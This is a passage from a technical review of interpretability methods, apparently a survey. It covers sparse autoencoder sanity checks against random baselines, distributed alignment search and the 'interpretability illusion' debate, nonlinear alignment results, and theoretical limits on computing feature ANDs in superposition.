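Pooling several runs can make a dictionary more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most reproducible ones. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. That training also made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction even though each contributes little.

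### When reconstruction hides a failure

Reproducible latents could still miss the features that generated the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial activations made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones.

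When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs, explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. An ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common features.

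This test is hard because the activations had roughly the number of dimensions given by the k log(d/k) rule for sparse optimisation, which is 20 × ln(160), or about 101. But TopK scored nearly perfectly when features were equally common, so the other SAE designs' failure there wasn't inevitable. TopK's success may not carry over to language models, where it had no clear advantage in the random-control tests.

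### Dictionaries with random directions

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether standard tests can distinguish a trained SAE from one with parts fixed at random values. They froze either the decoder or the encoder and trained everything else as usual. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

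The interpretability test has GPT-4o-mini describe a latent from up to 15 of its strongest examples, then use the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it. Half of them do, so guessing would score 0.5. The random baselines scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs 0.90. Among the baselines, the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88, but only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7 when the encoder was frozen. These scores came from a single run with 200 latents per SAE.

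The table shows three other tests on BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Recognition is how accurately one latent detects a concept, such as the language of a text. Editing measures whether changing latents can, for example, make the model say Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. The ranges cover two ways of drawing the random vectors.

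| SAE | Explained variance | Recognition | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43–0.57 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.55–0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.11–0.48 | 0.61–0.64 | 0.40–0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but this is true only if we pick the best baseline separately for each test. The frozen decoder comes closest on recognition but does much worse on reconstruction and editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does well on editing but not on recognition. By the study's own statistics, trained SAEs were significantly better across several layers and models in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for recognition and 20 of 30 for editing.

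The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Training can turn a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature up to 37 degrees towards it, giving a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a feature has almost no chance of lying within the allowed distance of any starting direction. A close match is therefore very unlikely, but training can still add a lot of information about the feature to the decoder.

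High recognition scores are weak evidence of learned features, because an SAE with a completely frozen random decoder scores close to a fully trained one. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track a given concept by chance. Editing was informative only in this layer, since most trained and random SAEs scored close to 0.5 in a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B.

Other tests separate learned dictionaries from random controls more clearly. Shi and colleagues report that on the indirect-object task, a frozen random decoder was markedly worse than trained dictionaries at controlling GPT-2's answer through a few latents. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on chess moves. Their best dictionaries scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a randomly initialised transformer. Linear probes scored 0.98. The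 dictionaries therefore captured information the model had learned about the board, but less of it than the probes did.

### Interpretable latents that miss similar texts

The interpretability score rarely shows what a latent misses, because its test set contains texts that activate the latent and random texts that don't, but few texts that should activate it but don't. A list of the latent's strongest examples also rarely shows what it misses.

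Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how often latents fail to activate on text similar to their activating examples, using a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with about a million latents. They showed a language model 15 examples that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar texts. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less.

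Flaws in the generated texts seldom explained why they failed to activate a latent. In a blind test, people rated 79 per cent of the texts that failed as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83 per cent for further real examples. About 6 per cent of interpretable latents therefore had poor sensitivity, even after the researchers excluded rare latents and those that didn't respond to short excerpts. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, which fits with absorption also becoming more common.

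### What the dictionary leaves out

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, h − ĥ, is called the residual. It could contain features that need more latents, or something that no sparse dictionary can represent. Making the dictionary larger helps to distinguish these. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted the unexplained share of the variance, as Shi and colleagues report, with

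0.186 + 2.708 × D^(−0.317)

where D is the number of latents. The formula gives 31 per cent for 16,384 latents and 22 per cent for a million. Making the dictionary 64 times larger therefore removes less than a third of the unexplained variance, and the formula never falls below 18.6 per cent. That limit is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries they measured, so it isn't proof that SAEs can never explain the rest.

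The residual also has structure. A linear map from the original activation could predict the residual's individual coordinates with an average R² between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary. It could predict the residual's squared length better, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger dictionaries also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Missing features are one explanation for why a linear map can predict a dictionary's reconstruction error from the activation. If the dictionary has no latent for French, the French part of the activation stays in the error, and a linear map can often predict it. But the sparsity penalty can produce the same result even when no features are missing. If it makes every latent 10 per cent too weak, the error is about a tenth of the activation, which a linear map predicts almost perfectly. Predictability therefore shows that the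 errors are systematic, but not that they contain missing features.

### Comparisons with simple probes

Someone who wants to detect a concept may care only whether a latent works better than a simpler method, not whether it is the model's own unit. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. They report that linear probes and the difference between average activations with and without the concept both did better than SAE latents. SAEs were also uncompetitive at steering. The comparison slightly disadvantaged SAEs for the smaller model, because the dictionary came from the version before instruction tuning.

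Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs are more useful for probing with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Probes trained on SAE latents did better than ordinary logistic regression on some datasets but worse on average in all four conditions. Adding these probes to a collection of other probes didn't consistently help either.

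In SAEBench, SAEs scored higher than simple baselines, neurons and principal components, on recognising concepts and on automated interpretability. Those baselines are unsupervised, like SAEs, whereas the probes that beat SAEs learned each concept from labelled examples. Steering comparisons also depend on which latents researchers choose and how strongly they change them, so poor results with one selection method don't rule out better results with another. Comparisons on named concepts also don't measure how well SAEs find concepts that nobody has labelled.

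A probe outperforming a dictionary's latents is weak evidence that the dictionary has missed the model's own features. If the model splits a concept such as "written in capitals" into several features, a probe trained on that label would classify it better than any single latent, even in a correct dictionary. The probe can also use anything that tends to accompany the concept, such as French names in French texts, even if the model represents the names separately.

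Success at a task is equally weak evidence that a latent matches one of the model's features, since random directions can recognise concepts nearly as well as trained ones. Zhang and Wang judge dictionaries by what people need from an explanation: one concept per latent, no duplicates, no missing concepts, no dead latents and few active latents per input. Unlike the definition of canonical units, these criteria don't require a unique dictionary. Two different dictionaries could meet them by describing the same activations at different levels of detail, and the model might not compute with the units of either.

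## Finding a chosen variable by intervening on a subspace

A researcher who already suspects that a model computes a particular variable can search for a subspace that represents it, without building a dictionary of everything in the activation. Swapping the subspace's contents between two inputs should change the output as a change in that variable would. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a method called distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the strategy "what-then-where", since the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches the activations for its variables.

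### Exchanging part of an activation

DAS runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and gives the base activation the source's values within one subspace:

h′ = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Multiplying the difference between the two activations by Qᵀ gives its component along each of these vectors, and multiplying these components by Q turns them back into a vector in activation space.

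Suppose the subspace is the single direction (1, 1)/√2, the base activation is (2, 0) and the source activation is (1, 3). The source minus the base is (−1, 3), whose inner product with the direction is 1.41. The formula therefore adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1) to the base, giving (3, 1). The new activation's component along the chosen direction is 2.83, the same as the source's. Its component along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 is still 1.41, the same as the base's.

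The J-space swaps in Claude and the moves around the circle of days also changed a small part of an activation, but the researchers fixed the directions before intervening. DAS learns its directions from the effects of the exchange.

Finding the subspace requires knowing what effect the intervention should have. In the main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to look at four objects w, x, y and z and decide whether (w = x) = (y = z), meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes two variables, "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches", and compares them. For the base input (A, A, B, B), both are true, so the answer is yes. In the source input (C, D, E, E), the left pair doesn't match. If only the left variable changes to its value in the source, the algorithm's answer becomes no. Replacing the base's values in the subspace that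 encodes the left variable with the source's values should therefore make the network answer no as well.

DAS leaves the network's weights unchanged and adjusts Q by gradient descent to make the network's answers after such exchanges match the algorithm's. The share of answers that match is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The researcher still has to choose the layer and, in the original method, the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the number of dimensions, and applies this version to the language model Alpaca.

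### Two perfect scores with different meanings

The table shows the best accuracy that DAS reached for three hypotheses about the small network. Guessing would give about 0.5.

| Hypothesised variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs' matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| The left pair's match only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| The identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

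In the first layer, a search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60 for the two matches, so the network represents them along directions that mix neurons. The scores are somewhat inflated, because Geiger and colleagues measured them on the data used to learn Q and report the best of three runs. But the hypothesis about the first object was scored the same way and stayed near chance.

They also looked for a smaller part of the left match's subspace that holds the first object's identity. Accuracy was again about 0.5, which suggests that the subspace represents the match itself.

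The same check gave a different result for BERT. Geiger and colleagues used a version trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, with pairs that differ in a single word. For example, talking to someone in a taxi implies talking to someone in a car. DAS found a subspace for "the first word implies the second" with an accuracy of 1.00. But a second search within that subspace found a way to exchange the identities of the words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. Exchanging both words also exchanges the relation between them, so the original test couldn't distinguish a subspace that represents the relation from one that represents the words. A perfect score shows that a subspace contains enough information to determine the variable, but the model may not have computed the variable yet.

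Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and found that DAS was the best at locating chosen variables in language models, while SAE latents were no better than neurons. This comparison fairly measures how well each method finds a named variable, but DAS, unlike SAEs, learns from examples of the desired effect.

### A pathway that is normally inactive

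An exchange can also work by a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. An input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x. All the information passes through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

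We can also exchange the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 between a source input of 5 and a base input of 1. The activations differ by (4, 0, 4), so the formula adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation (1, 0, 1). The result is (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had exchanged the third unit. The exchange uses the first unit's information about the input to change the second unit, which affects the output, although nothing connects the two units in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit causally disconnected, the second dormant and the result an interpretability illusion.

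MLP layers provide many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a variable that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second in the indirect-object task. Inhibition heads pass this information to the mover heads through the residual stream, and earlier work had found no significant contribution from the MLP layer in between.

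They ran DAS in that MLP layer and in the residual stream just after it, and measured how much each exchange reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the average preference, and a larger one reverses it.

| Exchanged part | Reduction in preference | Answers switched to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
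| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Exchanging the single direction in the MLP layer removes almost half the preference, although exchanging the whole layer slightly strengthens it. Most of the direction's effect disappears when its disconnected part is removed, as expected if that part supplies the information. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also derived a residual-stream direction without DAS, by calculating the change that would most shift the mover heads' attention between the names. Exchanging this direction reduced the preference by 111.5 per cent, which is good independent evidence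 that the residual stream carries the variable along a single direction.

The same mechanism may explain other researchers' finding that small changes to a layer's weights could replace a fact in a language model even when the layer didn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that exchanging one direction is approximately equivalent to such a change in the weights, so an edit could also work by activating a dormant direction.

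### What counts as an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these are ordinary facts about distributed representations. Activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part too. To show that removing this part is a bad test, they remove it from the direction of the toy network's third unit, (0, 0, 1), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). An exchange along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that carries the information seems to fail.

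But this result comes from leaving the remaining vector at a length of 0.45. Exchanging a direction requires a vector of length one, and after rescaling the output is 5, so the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy larger. However, the misleading direction also passes, so the test still can't distinguish it from the third unit in this network. This is because the network has only one output, and every direction that affects it has the same connected part. GPT-2's MLP layers have hundreds of outputs, so the test can distinguish directions there.

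Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in the toy network are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating its hidden layer makes the misleading direction take the role of the third unit. But they argue that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The direction in the MLP layer has an accuracy of 4.2 per cent by the usual measure of DAS, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Their own study of Alpaca reached about 85 per cent, even on prompts that differed from those used for the search. Makelov and colleagues argue that accuracy is too strict a measure here. Several components often share a signal, so they think a component that consistently removes half the preference matters even if it seldom changes the answer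 by itself.

Wu and colleagues are right that checking the accuracy would have led anyone to reject this direction, but the misleading direction in the toy network has perfect accuracy, so a high score doesn't rule out a dormant pathway. A high score shows that the output depends on the subspace during the exchange. To show that the model uses the subspace in an ordinary run, we also need evidence that the part connected to the output normally varies with the variable.

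### Aligning any network with any algorithm

DAS looks for flat subspaces, but *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form of the idea that doesn't require flatness. An invertible function turns the activation into a vector with a separate part for each variable and one for everything that doesn't affect the behaviour. The researcher exchanges one part and converts the vector back into an activation. DAS is the case in which the function is a rotation.

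Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm if the alignment function can be arbitrarily complicated. These assumptions include that different inputs produce different activations, and that for every possible output, some activation makes the rest of the network produce it.

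Roughly, these assumptions let the function perform the algorithm's computation. Because each activation identifies its input, the function can compute whether w equals x and store the result as a separate part, even if the network never compares the two. When the function converts the exchanged parts back, it can produce an activation that leads the network to give the answer the algorithm requires.

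Their experiments show that trained functions can do this in practice. With non-linear functions, accuracy on the hierarchical matching task exceeded 80 per cent in networks with random weights. The first layer's advantage over later layers, which had seemed to show where the network computes the matches, also disappeared. On the indirect-object task, accuracy reached 100 per cent in randomly initialised language models. The functions also aligned the smallest Pythia models with the algorithm for this task, although those models can't solve it.

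The simplicity of the function is therefore part of the evidence. When DAS finds a variable, it shows that a rotation is enough to isolate it. Restricting the function to a rotation is sensible because later layers start by multiplying the activation by a matrix, so they can easily read a variable in this form. But as Sutter and colleagues point out, models also seem to represent some information non-linearly, and there is no principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

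Rotations don't remove the problem completely either. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance. It didn't improve accuracy on small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They took these results as a sign that DAS can't create new behaviour from random structure. The results also show that even a rotation can find usable structure in a large enough random layer, so a score needs a random network of the same size as a control.

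Sutter and colleagues found that simpler functions became enough for perfect accuracy as a Pythia model trained. So even if a trained network and a random control can both reach 100 per cent, the complexity of the function each one needs may show what training contributed.

### A dictionary built from averages

Averages offer a simpler way to find directions for chosen variables. In their 2024 study of sparse autoencoders, Makelov, Lange and Nanda built a supervised dictionary for GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They described each prompt by three properties: the repeated name, the other name, and which comes first. The dictionary has one vector for every value of each property, and an activation should be close to

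h ≈ average + v(repeated name) + v(other name) + v(order)

The vector for "Tom" as the repeated name is the average activation over all prompts in which Tom is repeated, minus the average over all prompts. With 100 possible names, there are 100 × 99 × 2 = 19,800 combinations of names and order, but the dictionary has only 100 + 100 + 2 = 202 vectors. If the dictionary works, each property contributes nearly the same vector whatever the others are.

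The researchers tested the dictionary in three ways. To test sufficiency, they replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and checked whether the model still preferred the right name. To test necessity, they removed the reconstructed information, kept the remainder, and checked whether the preference disappeared. To test control, they subtracted the vector for one value, such as Tom, added the vector for another, and compared the output with the output after copying in an activation from a prompt that had the new value.

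Each test can reveal a problem that the others would not. A dictionary could pass the sufficiency test even if the rest of the activation holds a second copy of the same information, which the necessity test would reveal. It could pass both tests but mix two properties in one vector, so an edit would change both. The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests, but the SAEs were less successful at controlling the model. The same activations contained directions that worked better, so the SAEs' poor control comes from their latents.

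Averages isolate a property only if it varies independently of the others. Researchers can arrange this by writing the prompts themselves, but in ordinary text properties are often correlated. If some French texts contain slang and no other texts do, subtracting the average for the other texts from the average for French texts gives a French direction that includes some slang. Hedging causes the same kind of mixing in a small SAE.

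### Latents that match a feature but stay silent

When researchers know a feature's direction, they can also check whether an SAE's latent for it works as expected. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) did this in a toy model that stores 22 features well in eight dimensions. For each feature, he took the latent whose direction was closest to the feature's, ignoring sign, then presented the feature alone and checked whether the latent became active.

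In a good dictionary, all 22 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.9, but two of these latents never activated. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, 17 of the 22 nearest latents never activated. Bal describes these 17 in his summary as features that passed the 0.9 threshold, but most of the degraded dictionary's latents were poor matches, and he names only one inactive latent that passed. When he retrained both dictionaries under stricter numerical settings, 18 features had a good match in the degraded one, and three of those latents never activated. The good dictionary again had two inactive latents among 22.

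All five silent matches in the second experiment had the same cause. The toy model stores some pairs of features in opposite directions, such as French and dogs on a single neuron. If an SAE learns a latent that points along French, its direction matches dogs equally well when the comparison ignores sign. But the encoder lets only positive values through, so the latent is never active for dogs. A comparison that took sign into account would have shown that the dictionary has no latent for dogs.

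Such a latent can still be used for steering. When Bal forced it to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, the missing feature rose by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other features. Switching the latent off had no effect on the feature, because the latent was already off. A direction that works for steering may therefore be useless for monitoring.

Bal also tried the comparison on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, estimating a direction for each of 83 concepts by subtracting the average activation on eight prompts without the concept from the average on eight prompts with it. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5. One of those latents was silent, but seven is too few to estimate how often this happens. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which may be due more to the rough estimates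 of the directions than to the latent itself.

### Searching for a concept's curve

A set of averages also works for a variable with a few values, but not for one such as a release year, where it would treat 1974 and 1975 as unrelated. Modell's probe for curves instead chooses a smooth function f of the variable and a linear readout w together, to minimise the average of

(f(z) − wᵀh − b)²

where z is the variable's value, h is the activation and b is a constant. The function must have an average of zero and a variance of one, because otherwise f = 0 would always fit perfectly. Each further function must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and a penalty on sharp bends keeps the functions from fitting accidents in the data.

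For example, if a model arranges the months in a circle, a linear readout can't predict the month's number well, because December and January are neighbours on the circle but their numbers are 11 apart. The readout can predict the sine and cosine of the month's angle, and the probe would find these functions without anyone suggesting a circle.

The probe then measures how the activation changes with each function. This gives the direction along which the model writes that function, which can differ from the readout w, as it did for French in the layer with directions 60 degrees apart. The method recovers the stored direction only if the variable is independent of everything else in the activation, as Modell assumes. Release years probably aren't independent, since musical styles change over the decades, so the curve for years may include some information about style.

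Modell also applied the probe to about 17,400 places in the United States. After a rotation that made each function nonzero in as few places as possible, many functions picked out individual states. A probe for latitude and longitude alone would have missed this part of the representation.

In the steering experiment on release years in Llama 2 7B, Modell added the vector for a target year to the activation at the end of a song, film or book title. The effect peaked between layers 8 and 14, depending on the work's decade, and was gone by layer 20. This intervention is less precise than the exchange in DAS because it adds the new year without removing the old one. An exchange would be a better test of whether the original year on the curve normally determines the answer.

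The probe also needs many labelled examples, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models. When fewer are available, Modell suggests first reducing the number of dimensions, but this could discard small features that the model depends on.

### What a hypothesis can miss

Claims tested with these methods are more specific and easier to refute than those from an unsupervised dictionary. Geiger and colleagues' network could have failed the test for matching pairs, just as it failed the test for the first object's identity. Researchers don't have to guess how many features the layer has or hope that a useful one gets its own latent. They can also look directly for a plane or a curve, which an SAE tends to divide into many latents.

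However, this method can only find variables that the researcher thought to look for. Suppose a model has three separate features for different uses of capitals, a possibility that Gurnee and colleagues raised. A researcher looking for "written in capitals" could find a three-dimensional subspace that passes every exchange test, and conclude that the model has one general variable. Finding three separate latents in an SAE might be the first sign that this hypothesis is wrong. BERT's subspace for implication was misleading in the same way until Geiger and colleagues looked for the words inside it.

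Rival hypotheses can also fit equally well. Sutter and colleagues cite a result by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that many different algorithms can be aligned with the same network. More varied inputs can rule out some of these algorithms, but only if they predict different outputs after an exchange. A failed search is also hard to interpret, because the variable could be in another layer, at another token, or in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

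## How a network computes with features that share neurons

The methods above look for values that a layer already contains. A model also has to compute new values from them. Suppose it represents French and dogs as two features, each either 0 or 1, and a later layer needs to know whether a text is in French and mentions a dog. No linear readout can give this AND exactly. If a readout gives 0 for neither feature and 0 for each feature alone, it also gives 0 for both together, because a linear map only adds up their contributions. With a nonlinear step, one neuron is enough:

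ReLU(French + dog − 1)

The AND of two features is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, so a layer can't have a separate neuron for each pair.

Storage is much less of a problem. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a random code must be for threshold units to read every pairwise AND correctly with high probability. Each unit adds the readings of two features and checks whether the sum is above a threshold. For 20 active features out of 10,000, the formula gives about 3,600 dimensions with a threshold of 1.5, and about 2,700 with a threshold near 1.58. The higher threshold helps because many more pairs have one active member than two, so a false AND has more chances to occur than a missed one. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large codes. Its estimate of 2,700 dimensions is not far above the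 2,300 that Vompa's result required for reading the features themselves. However, the readout needs a separate unit for each of about 50 million pairs.

### Sharing neurons between pairs

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a way to compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it stays at zero unless at least two of its features are active. To read the AND of two features, one averages all the neurons that connect to both.

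Suppose three neurons each connect to both the "French" and "dogs" features. One also connects to "is a poem", another to "is a question", and the third to "mentions food".

| Text | Poem neuron | Question neuron | Food neuron | Average | Correct AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French prose about a dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| French prose without a dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French poem about a dog | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
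| French poem without a dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| French poem that asks a question, without a dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer for the first four texts. The last text produces a false detection because two of the three neurons respond to French together with something other than a dog. The sharing that causes this error also produces the saving. The poem neuron also helps detect "French poem" and "poem about a dog", so it is used for three pairs.

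The errors shrink when more neurons connect to each pair. If 2,000 neurons each connect to 100 out of 1,000 features, a typical pair has about 20 neurons in common, and any third feature connects to about two of those. So if a text is in French but doesn't mention a dog, each other active feature adds about 0.1 to the reading. When few features are active, the 2,000 neurons can approximate most of the 499,500 ANDs. Some pairs will still fail because they have too few neurons in common, or because a third feature connects to too many of those neurons.

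Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed limit on active features, a layer can keep the error below ε for every pair if its number of neurons grows in proportion to (log d)⁸/ε², where d is the number of features. This number grows very slowly with d, but it is already large for a million features, which form 500 billion pairs. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ d)⁸ is then about 25 billion. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion, which is more than one neuron per pair. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so this isn't a practical estimate, and the number of neurons needed could be higher or lower.

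This result assumes that each input feature has its own coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer must also handle interference between them, and the required width grows roughly with the square root of d.

Errors also build up when one such layer feeds another. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the AND layers with correction layers, which move values that are nearly 0 or 1 even closer to 0 or 1. They sketch a proof that a network of width m can then compute logical circuits with roughly m^1.5 features per layer, on nearly all sufficiently sparse inputs. If language models correct errors like this, small changes to an activation should barely affect the output. Hänni and colleagues cite such plateaus in GPT-2 Small as weak evidence, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions newer evidence of error correction for specific features in large language models.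 The steps that Gupta and colleagues found around the circle of days would also be consistent with error correction.

### How many new features a layer can compute

A layer with m dimensions can represent exponentially many sparse features, up to about 2^(cm) for some constant c. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a much lower limit on how many features a network can compute. In its main example, a task is an ordered list of N pairs of features, and the network must output the AND of each pair in that order. The same architecture must be able to perform every such task, with only its parameters changing.

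The proof is a counting argument. N pairs can appear in N! different orders, and each order requires different parameters. A network whose parameters take up B bits has at most 2^B possible settings, so

B ≥ log₂(N!) ≈ N log₂ N − 1.44 N

If the network has a fixed number of m × m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, B is proportional to m². The number of ANDs it can compute is then at most

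N ≤ C · m² / log m

for some constant C. For example, a single 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with eight bits per weight has 8 million bits, which is enough for at most about 460,000 ANDs. By comparison, Vompa's formula for storage gives room for about 7 × 10²⁴ features in 1,000 dimensions, if only two are active and a 1 per cent chance of failure is acceptable.

The limit still holds for networks that answer incorrectly on a fixed share of inputs, provided that share is below one half and each input activates exactly one of the listed pairs. Without this restriction on the inputs, a network that always answered "no" could score well, because most pairs of features aren't on the list.

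Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit. They assign each AND a random set of neurons and send both of its inputs to that set. Inputs used in many ANDs need a different arrangement, closer to that of Hänni and colleagues. The networks have a constant number of layers and about √N log N neurons, and they give exact answers when at most two inputs are active. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by k·2^k and a logarithm. For k = 20, k·2^k is about 21 million.

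The limit doesn't contradict the earlier construction, in which the number of neurons grows much more slowly than the number of ANDs. Computing all pairs in a fixed order is a single task, and log₂ 1 = 0, so the counting argument gives no limit there. The earlier neuron count also excludes the weights needed to read each AND out of the layer, whereas Adler and Shavit require the outputs to fit into the same m dimensions as the inputs.

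For the same reason, the bound doesn't determine how many features a particular trained network computes. A network that computes only one regular set of combinations could need fewer parameters, and more layers or more precise weights raise the limit. The order of the outputs matters less, because even if the network may produce them in any order, the required number of bits still grows at least in proportion to N, as long as the list contains no more than half of all possible pairs.

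Adler and Shavit conclude that there is a limit to how far a model can be compressed without losing abilities. Shi and colleagues reply that this conclusion requires showing that the model's tasks fit the assumptions behind it. The limit is most relevant where a language model has to learn arbitrary combinations, such as which first names go with which surnames.

### A hundred functions with fifty neurons

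These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Small networks provide some evidence that it can. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained toy models that computed absolute values in superposition, and Adler and Shavit report that later work found their own method of routing inputs in small trained networks.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. The obvious solution gives 50 of the ReLUs a neuron each and ignores the rest. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error and used several neurons for each function, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues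 called this "compressed computation" because they could not establish whether it depended on sparse inputs, as computation in superposition should.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The inputs reached the output both through the neurons and directly through a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. In that stream each input had a fixed random direction, and these directions overlapped by about 0.03 on average. The direct route therefore returned each input together with a small mixture of the others, which the neurons had to correct. Their actual target was

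y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix containing the overlaps with their signs reversed. When the researchers set M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution. Increasing the size of random entries in M lowered the loss until they reached about 0.03, after which it rose again.

The network still needed the mixing after it had learned a good solution. When the researchers continued training it without mixing, its loss immediately rose to that of the obvious solution. They did not fully explain how the network exploited the mixing. Its neurons mostly used the 50 directions in which M was largest, but weights the researchers derived from M alone did not reach as low a loss.

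*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) then removed the direct route, so that M was zero, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Heimersheim had co-written both earlier studies, so he was partly revising his own result.

The choice of loss can determine whether a network shares neurons between functions. Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and ignore another, with errors of 0 and 1, or share neurons to compute both, with an error of 0.8 on each. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so a squared loss favours ignoring one function. The fourth powers of the errors add up to 1 and 0.82, so a fourth-power loss favours sharing.

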